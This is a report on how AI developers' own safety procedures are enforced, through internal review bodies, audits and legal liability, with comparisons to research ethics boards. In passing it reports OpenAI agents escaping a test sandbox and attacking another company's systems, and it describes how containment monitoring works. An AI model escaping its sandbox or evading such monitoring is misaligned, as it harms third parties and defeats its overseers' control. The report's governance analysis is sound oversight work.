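# Enforcing AI developers' internal safety procedures through internal review or legal liability

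## What internal safety procedures are and what enforcing them requires

An internal safety procedure is a rule that an AI developer sets for its own conduct, such as a requirement to test a model before anyone uses it, to isolate it during the tests or to monitor what it does. The developers that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other "frontier developers", which train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer usually publishes its main procedures, and the levels of risk that trigger them, in a safety framework, though companies have their own titles for this document, such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found twelve companies that had published one.

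Internal safety procedures are rules that AI developers write for themselves, and following them can take a lot of time and money. Whether a developer still follows them when they become expensive depends on who checks and what happens after a breach. A review body inside the company can check, or someone outside management can do so by bringing a legal claim.

### What the procedures cover

Capability tests come first, because most of the other rules depend on their results. The developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, sorts cyberattack capability into three tiers. A tier 1 model offers roughly what an attacker could get from public sources. A tier 3 model, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws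 in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Tests can miss abilities that users later discover, so OpenAI treats a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

When a model crosses a threshold, stricter safeguards apply. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company maintains separately from the document it wrote for regulators.

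A model under test may be very capable but not yet trained to behave well, so developers run it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what it can reach. OpenAI's current position, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is that frontier training should happen without live internet access and that teams of its strongest models should keep trying to break out of the sandbox to test its security.

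Monitoring covers activity that isolation doesn't block. It matters most for agents, models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one monitoring system. Automated detectors watch the model as it works and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

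Other procedures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI lists safeguards such as encryption, logging, staff screening and requiring several people to approve access.

Approval rules connect the other procedures by setting conditions for continuing development or deployment. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when staff use it for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists related commitments in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

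### Why a self-written rule needs enforcement

A company can change the safety procedures it wrote for itself, and two did so while Stelling and colleagues were scoring their frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI-driven AI research with a figure, such as doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The next version of its framework kept the threshold but removed the figure. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it published a long explanation.

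None of this proves that practice got worse. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, and some old commitments may have been badly written. OpenAI promises to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its governance framework, which lets outsiders see the change but gives them no power to stop it.

Management can also waive a rule without changing it. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's wording: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." The Anthropic policy they scored gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of that policy.

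There is a decent case for this discretion. Nobody yet knows which tests are good, and a rule written two years ago may require a test that no longer measures anything, which takes time the company could have spent on a better one. But people would make the same request whether a rule was obsolete or just inconvenient, and they may not be sure themselves which it is.

Outsiders struggle to tell the difference, especially before release. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors analyze it, whatever the company discloses. A model used only by staff produces no such signals. It may also run with fewer restrictions, since companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*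 (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Researchers have to guess at much of how companies run these systems, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, describes its own account as speculative.

Regulators are not much better off. An AI regulator mostly learns what the company reports, whereas American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note. The power to demand documents helps only if the regulator already knows what to ask for and whom to ask.

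Until the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI disclosed this itself the following month. A customer or regulator probably could not have discovered it from a released product.

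### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcing a procedure requires a rule, detection of a breach, a report, a judgment and a sanction. The rule has to be clear enough that people can tell a breach from compliance. Somebody has to notice the breach and report it to a person or body with the power to act. That person or body has to judge whether the company broke the rule and whether any excuse holds. Whoever broke the rule then has to face a penalty, or at least the forbidden conduct has to stop.

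Suppose a developer's framework requires a three-week test for biological-weapons risks before any release, and launch is one week away. An earlier version of the model passed the test last month, but the model has had more training since then. The product lead proposes to count the old result and launch on time.

Whether this is a breach depends on the wording of the rule. It is one if the framework requires a test of the final version, but if the framework requires tests "as appropriate", the product lead has broken no rule and there is nothing to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such discretionary wording, especially in promises to pause development. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify.

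Even if the rule is clear, somebody has to notice that the test report is older than the model. An engineer on the testing team would see this at once, but a reader of the published safety report probably would not, because it might give only the test's name and result. An internal audit unit could compare the dates. Such a unit checks whether a company's controls work, and it reports to the board so that it does not depend on the managers it checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as standard in listed companies and banks. However, they found little evidence that anyone inside or outside the company was giving AI developers this sort of assurance about compliance with their safety frameworks.

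The engineer tells her manager, who also wants to launch on time. If he tells no one else, the procedure won't be enforced. She needs a way to bypass him and reach a review body, a director or a regulator, and some confidence that using it won't end her career.

Whoever receives the report has to decide whether a month of extra training changed the model enough to matter. The product lead may have a good answer to this technical question, but an executive who has promised investors a launch date should probably not settle it alone.

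Finally, enforcement requires a sanction. Before launch, the obvious one is to hold the model back for two weeks until the test is done. After launch, it could be a fine, damages or a dismissal.

### When following the rule pays

The incentive fits in one line. Call the cost of following a rule C, the chance that a breach is found and punished p, and the loss that then follows L. A company that follows the rule pays C for certain. A company that breaks it expects to lose p × L. So a company that weighs only costs follows the rule when

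C < p × L.

In the invented case, suppose the two-week delay costs $20 million and a punished breach would cost $100 million (L) in fines, damages and lost contracts. Punishment requires detection, report, judgment and sanction all to work, so p is the product of their chances. If each step works 70% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, p is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. Then p × L is about $24 million, which is more than the delay costs, and the company runs the test. If staff become more afraid to speak up and the report step works only half the time, p falls to about 0.17 and p × L to about $17 million. The company then skips the test, even though the rule and the penalty haven't changed.

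The size of the penalty matters too. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a developer can pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If L consisted only of that fine, even certain punishment would give a developer a financial reason to follow only the rules that cost less than $1 million to follow. Real procedures can cost far more. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in summer 2026, and wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53, which also lowers p.

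The condition leaves out a good deal, including the benefits a developer gets from following some procedures even without the threat of punishment. A developer that guards its weights, for example, protects its most valuable property. This may be part of the reason Stelling and colleagues found the best security commitments much more precise than the best commitments on preventing misuse (74% against 40% on their scale), though they suggest a different reason, that security teams could borrow from established practice.

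This account also leaves out conscience. Plenty of people would run the biological-weapons test because they don't want to help anyone build such a weapon. OpenAI says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. That may be true, but it did this a few months after a very public failure, when worry about lawsuits and reputation would also have been a reason to wait. An outsider can't separate these motives.

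Reputation could count as part of L, except that it doesn't need a judge. Customers and job applicants can turn away from a developer because of a rumour. But they have to hear the rumour first, so reputation is a weak check on what happens in internal testing.

The condition also assumes that someone decided to break the rule. An engineer who misconfigures a sandbox by accident made no such decision, and a larger penalty won't make her more careful. At best, it gives the company a reason to pay beforehand for a second person to check her work.

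Finally, managers make a company's decisions, and a manager has his own C and L. The product lead's bonus depends on this quarter's launch. If a fine arrives in three years, the company will pay it, and he may be working somewhere else. So running the test can be in the company's interest but not in his. A safety officer can be biased the other way. If he takes the blame for every accident and gets no credit for any launch, he has reason to block too much.

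### Two families of mechanism

One way to carry out the five steps is through an internal review body, a committee or officer, in the company or on its board, who judges whether the procedures have been met. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example. Such a body can read the test logs, question the engineers and stop a launch before anyone gets hurt. But it often depends on the people it is supposed to restrain. Executives may choose its members, control what it sees and overrule its advice. In the invented case, it could catch the stale test within a day, but the chief executive could still go ahead with the launch.

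The other way is to give a person or body outside management an externally enforceable right, a legal claim that they can take to a court or regulator and that management cannot waive. A court can award money or grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A lawsuit can also lead to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. This may be the first time anyone outside the company sees the test dates. But the claimant has to suspect something before suing, and by then the model may have been on sale for a year.

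Several kinds of claimant can hold such a right. In the case of the skipped test they would be:

- a state, acting through its attorney general or a regulator, which could seek a penalty where a statute binds the company to its published framework;
- an injured party, who could sue for negligence (harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care) and point to the skipped test as evidence;
- an employee, such as the engineer, if the company punished her for reporting;
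- a shareholder, who could claim that the directors ignored a warning or that the company misled investors about its testing.

A member of the public whom the model has not harmed usually cannot sue a developer for breaching its safety procedures. To do so, they need a private right of action, which is a statutory right to go to court without waiting for the government.

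## How AI developers' internal review bodies work

Before OpenAI releases a powerful model, four groups take part in the decision: the staff who test it, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group, top management, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The release can go ahead if management approves it and the board doesn't intervene.

The rules for this process are in an appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework's latest version dates from April 2025, though most of its content goes back to December 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that it no longer fitted the systems it was building. Until a replacement appears, the April 2025 version is the best guide to who decides what. In May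 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September the company used it to classify Astra.

### One release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance what OpenAI's systems can do. A big change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can also be covered. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

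OpenAI staff begin with automated tests. For each test, the company has already set an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

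In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical threat. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't reached that level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of attacks by human experts. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not just the test scores.

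If the model is at the High level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. For the biology model, the safeguards might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users and giving only vetted customers full access. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose better safeguards if it finds the current ones insufficient. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the safety reviewers have to consider the harm from delay, even though that is already management's job.

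The group also considers what competitors have released. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates. This person decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

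A chief executive who ignored a clear warning from the group would still risk many colleagues finding out, and some of them might resign or speak publicly. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Any employee can also report a suspected violation. The risk of exposure is a real constraint on the chief executive, but it depends on employees asking for the summary.

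OpenAI's board has the strongest power in this process because it can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, but the appendix doesn't require management to wait for the committee before a launch. If the board reverses a decision after launch, OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights it has already published.

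The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and is also covered by an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", an unusual request from a new director about to oversee a company's internal safety. Given these views, he probably won't approve things out of politeness, but he is only one member of the committee.

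### Models that never reach the release stage

This process mostly covers deployment. OpenAI reviews a model during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, so a bad forecast can prevent a model from being reviewed at all. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also attributed the gap in monitoring before the Hugging Face incident to a bad forecast, saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

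The framework is stricter about models at the "Critical" level, which is above High. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one, but Astra reached that level while the update was still under way.

The framework doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its rule, because it doesn't say where OpenAI must write down its standard for safeguards or who outside management must approve it. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, and its September announcement of Astra's status included a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. It can therefore argue that it specified the standard in time. A critic could answer that a standard means little when the company writes it for a model it already has and badly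 wants to release.

OpenAI has since moved towards earlier review. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The ideal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company presents this as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn it into rules. In November, OpenAI wrote that staff "may" review decisions between stages with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear when they must do so.

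### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic gives much of this work to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its 2025 policy, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities and, if necessary, another on its safeguards. The officer and the chief executive then made the decision together and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards reports.

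Because the officer shared the decision, he could in principle hold up a release by refusing to agree, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't do. But Jared Kaplan, who held the post in 2025, was also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he was judging models he had helped to build.

Employees could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take reports about the officer himself to a board member. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. The engineer with the stale biological-weapons test would be better off with this reporting route than if she could only tell her manager.

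The Trust's power to choose directors works more slowly. It could influence management over several years, if managers know that a board chosen by the Trust will eventually judge their record. But the Trust didn't vote on releases, and choosing new directors won't stop an imminent launch.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers gave less detail about their reviewers. This table is based on the frameworks they published in 2025, which they are free to revise.

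| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews, and who appoints them | Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council; appointment unclear | A leadership team; appointment unclear | Individual "risk owners" whom xAI designates; no standing committee |
| What they see | A safety case for each dangerous capability level the model has reached | Test results, safeguards and the remaining risk | Benchmark results, such as how often the model answers restricted questions |
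| Which stages they cover | Release, and large-scale internal use for some risks | Development and release | Mainly release |
| Who can overrule them | Unclear | Unclear; the leadership team itself approves release | Unclear |
| What the company publishes | Model cards and safety reports | Model cards and research papers | Model cards |

The row on overruling is the least informative, and the problem goes beyond these three companies. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied left unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

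It is hard to tell from a developer's safety framework whether its internal review body is weak. Google DeepMind's council, for example, might have an effective veto that everyone in the company knows about and respects, but a regulator couldn't learn that from reading the framework.

### How the frameworks score on governance

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure such gaps by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they gave their reasoning, quotations from the framework and a suggestion for improvement. They then weighted the criteria to get an overall score.

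Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copies its competitors' best practice on each criterion. Suppose there are two companies and two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 75% for its risk officer and 0% for audit, and the other scores the reverse. Each company averages 37.5%, but the peer ceiling is 75%.

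| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The governance gap is the largest by far. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis. If so, technical uncertainty is a poor excuse for weak governance, because a developer can write down who can stop a launch without a breakthrough in machine learning.

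The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

These scores are based on documents, though, not practice, and the researchers acknowledge that they measure the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Anthropic's 75% means that the company described its officer's job in some detail, but it is little evidence of what happens when the officer disagrees with the chief executive.

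### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The people who take the risk, such as a product team preparing a launch, have to manage it. A separate risk and compliance staff sets standards and challenges the product team. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

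OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group roughly fits the middle role, but the company's published arrangements don't describe an internal audit unit for the safety process. OpenAI does mention legal and compliance reviews in the framework it wrote for regulators, and outside firms audit its security.

In the example of the outdated biological-weapons test, the Safety Advisory Group might catch the problem in one launch. An auditor would check the last ten launches, comparing the date of each test with the date of the final model. If three tests were out of date, the board would learn that the problem went beyond one careless product lead.

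Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, was among the first to propose internal audit for frontier developers. Gomez and colleagues built on his work and set out the choices a developer would face, starting with what to audit. Auditors could examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether the dangerous-capability tests measure what they should. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence, but it requires scarce specialists and delays releases, and its findings go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, or they could examine governance: whether release conditions were met, whether concerns reached the right people and who overrode what.

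Governance audits seem the obvious starting point for a developer that wants to enforce its own procedures. Gomez and colleagues rate them as the type that costs least and interferes least with releases, and ordinary auditors already know most of the methods. For example, an auditor doesn't need advanced training in machine learning to check whether the Safety Advisory Group received a report before launch. But such an audit could find all the paperwork in order and miss that the test itself was useless, so the researchers also discuss combining all three types of audit.

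Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three releases. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but interrupt more people.

An auditor with access to the logs, code and incident records can check claims directly, but each extra person with such access could leak or steal something. The paper suggests tiered permissions, secure rooms and access that expires. It also favours flexible arrangements in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk but may find it harder to criticise their employer.

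The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require an audit department, and the company can choose who does the checking.

Schuett worried that auditors might not be independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. The same worry applies to the risk staff they would audit. In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its researchers by putting the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relies on reporting by Wired. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate.

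Chen has a point, because safety staff who work with researchers every day can object while a model is still easy to change, and will probably understand the model better. But their manager is now also responsible for research progress. The same concern would arise at a bank whose risk department reported to the head of trading.

A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial, admitting that her outlet should have asked for comment before publication.

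The two accounts are more similar than they sound, and differ partly over what counts as disbanding a team. In both, senior staff within existing teams take responsibility for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says these people all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and that the Preparedness team still exists.

Teams divided by subject could miss risks that cross subjects. OpenAI warns that a model that has strong hacking skills and can act on its own for long periods might get around the safeguards the company uses to track every other risk. A cyber team and an autonomy team could each judge the part they review to be tolerable. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still consider the two together, so the new structure isn't obviously worse. The change also broke no rule, since the Preparedness Framework assigns no duty to the Preparedness team by name.

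### What the bodies have done under pressure

In an early case, Microsoft reportedly bypassed a joint safety board with OpenAI that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval, according to Roose's June 2024 report. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model and later acknowledged that it had. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

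The board might have approved the test if anyone had asked, in which case skipping the review changed little that time. But a review board can't do its job if it learns of a launch from users' complaints, however good its members are. The board also apparently imposed no penalty once it found out, so the next team in a hurry had less reason to ask for approval.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. After that, the Responsible Scaling Officer had no breach of the pledge to find. Under the 2025 policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the obvious check on the rewrite was the board's power to refuse it.

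There is a serious argument for what Anthropic did. If one careful developer stops and its competitors don't, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful companies. OpenAI's rule on competitors' safeguards had already given it some of this flexibility. But a company that is far ahead gives up little by pledging to pause. The pledge matters mainly when competitors are close, which is also when the argument for dropping it sounds most convincing.

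OpenAI's process offers even less protection against a change of rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but management decides, as it does for releases. A chief executive who finds a rule inconvenient therefore needs no more formal support to change it than to accept the risk of a particular launch. The board can intervene in either case.

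The best evidence in favour of internal review may be OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It shows that the company can shelve a model even when doing so is expensive, at least in the months after a public disaster.

OpenAI reports that it held the model back but does not say which person or body made the decision. Perhaps the Safety Advisory Group advised against release and the chief executive agreed, which would be a success for the group. If the chief executive had already decided against release, the group may not have affected the decision. If management wanted to launch and the board stopped it, that would be the strongest evidence so far that the committee has real power.

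OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, but not for models it never deploys. This probably makes internal review look worse than it is, because outsiders hear about warnings that management ignored but rarely about launches that reviewers stopped. A company can also claim that its reviewers stopped a launch without having to prove it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI admitted four outside evaluators in November. They may not provide the missing information, because their first assignments concern models, monitoring and training rather than management's decisions.

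## What research ethics committees and bank risk officers show about internal review

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model that the company's Safety Advisory Group advised against. Federal rules don't let the dean of an American medical school do the same with a risky drug trial. An institutional review board, a committee that judges whether a study is safe enough and fair to the people in it, must approve the trial first. Congress laid the foundations of this system in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service did not offer penicillin to Black men with syphilis for almost thirty years after it had become the standard treatment. Review boards have done a job like the Safety Advisory Group's for half a century. Senior risk officers in banks are newer, but there is better data on whether they work.

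### How a review board works

Most of the rules come from the Common Rule, which covers research on people that the federal government conducts or pays for. Twenty departments and agencies follow it, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for research on drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for it.

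A researcher sends the board a protocol (a detailed plan of the study) and the consent form that participants will sign. Boards may also ask for a CV and a medical licence. The board then approves the study, rejects it or asks for changes. It can approve the study only if the researchers have minimised the risks, if the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge gained, and if participants will learn enough to give informed consent. The board also checks that the researchers protect people's privacy and choose participants fairly, rather than picking those who are easy to find or manipulate.

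A board needs at least five members with varying backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist. The Energy Department's version of the membership rule, which FindLaw's *IRB membership* reproduces, requires at least one member who has no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflict of interest in a study can answer the board's questions about it but can't take part in the review.

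A research ethics board must review risky studies at a meeting with a majority of its members present, but one experienced member can approve some studies that carry minimal risk. After approval, researchers need the board's permission to change a study, must report unexpected harm promptly, and must submit riskier studies for another review at least once a year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) also lets the board suspend or terminate its approval.

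### The one-way veto in section 46.112

Either a university's institutional review board (IRB) or its management can stop a study. Management can reject a study that the IRB has approved, but under section 46.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Review by Institution*, officials "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The FDA's own *Review by institution* section contains the same sentence.

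OpenAI's management can approve a release on its own unless the board of directors steps in. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to section 46.112 because the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together. But Anthropic wrote that policy and could change it, while a university can't change section 46.112 because it is a federal regulation.

In the hypothetical launch with the outdated biological-weapons test, a chief executive who disliked the two-week delay could decide for himself under OpenAI's rules that last month's result was good enough. Under a rule like section 46.112, he would have to persuade the safety committee. He would lose very little legitimate authority, because he could still cancel the launch without the committee's approval if the product was bad or the market had changed.

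### Johns Hopkins and the threat to funding

An ethics committee's veto has force because the institution's federal funding depends on respecting it. A university that wants federal funds for research on people must first give the Department of Health and Human Services an "assurance", a written commitment to follow the rules. If the department suspends the assurance, the university's federally funded studies on people have to stop.

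It did this to Johns Hopkins University in July 2001. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, had died in early June after inhaling a chemical called hexamethonium in an asthma study. The department's Office for Human Research Protections (2001) spent three days at the university and sent its findings the next day. The FDA had never approved hexamethonium for inhalation, and the label on the researchers' supply restricted it to laboratory use, which the review board didn't know. A routine database search would have turned up published work linking the chemical to lung damage, but neither the researchers nor the board had found it. The first volunteer coughed and was short of breath for eight days. The researchers didn't report this promptly, and they gave the chemical to two more people, the second of whom was Roche.

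The board that approved the study could have refused it, but had never discussed it at a meeting. Most new studies at Hopkins were never discussed at a board meeting. At the medical school, 18 of the last 21 board meetings still had no minutes. The investigators praised the members' commitment and suspected that they had far too many studies to review. They also thought the medical school's boards had too few staff. The university provides those staff, so its management can weaken a board by understaffing it, without overruling its decisions.

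PBS's *Research Halt* reported that the suspension covered 2,400 experiments, 15,000 people and $300 million in federal funds. People already in a study could continue only if that was in their own interest. Hopkins called the decision "unwarranted" and warned that it could be devastating for ongoing trials, according to an Associated Press story carried by News On 6 (*Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*, 2001). Four days after the suspension, the office approved the university's plan to correct the problems (PBS NewsHour, *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research*, 2001).

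The office had written to Hopkins about some of the same weaknesses nine months earlier. That letter didn't fix them, but the loss of funding led to a plan within days. The plan doesn't prove that later reviews were better.

A suspension is an enormous penalty, but a board whose failures haven't killed anyone is unlikely to be punished. GAO found that the Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. About 1,800 organisations run review boards, so at four a year the office would need 450 years to visit them all. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and at that rate it would still need almost 14 years.

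### The fake medical device

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes how GAO investigators in 2008 invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address and asked three real review boards to approve a study of its product. The device was meant to help women heal after surgery, and it resembled several examples of significant-risk devices in FDA guidance. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, put the protocol together from information on the internet and forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher.

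One board approved the study unanimously. It asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The company claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board accepted this as proof that the device needed no further risk assessment, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. The board also never saw the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

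Another board asked for the results of those animal studies. Its manager worried about infection and sepsis, and an employee called the protocol "junk". The third board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and asked about the timing and location of the tests. One of its members later said that the study was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and that the board had voted unanimously to reject it. The investigators couldn't answer either board's questions, so they withdrew.

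All three boards had the same legal powers and received an application for the same device. The two that refused it asked for the evidence behind the applicant's claims. But none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence, so even a careful board can miss a lie if it only checks whether the science makes sense.

Kutz's test showed a gap in the veto. Management isn't allowed to overrule a board that refuses a study, but it may be able to find another board that will approve it. Two of the three boards in the test refused, yet a real company could have started testing on patients with the third board's approval. The test can't be used to estimate how often boards fail, because three is a tiny sample and the investigators had picked boards whose initial paperwork looked light.

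The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a protocol for adding a clinic to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. They may have only wanted a quick, honest review, but none of them could have known much about the fake board's competence. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board through an online form without checking the information on it. The department had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and assurance applications a month.

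ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* named the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies and, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, soon announced that it would close. The reviewer itself faced consequences for a bad review without anyone having been hurt. An AI developer could test its own committee the same way, by submitting a launch report with a planted error, such as an outdated test result, and seeing whether anyone noticed.

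### Whether review boards protect people

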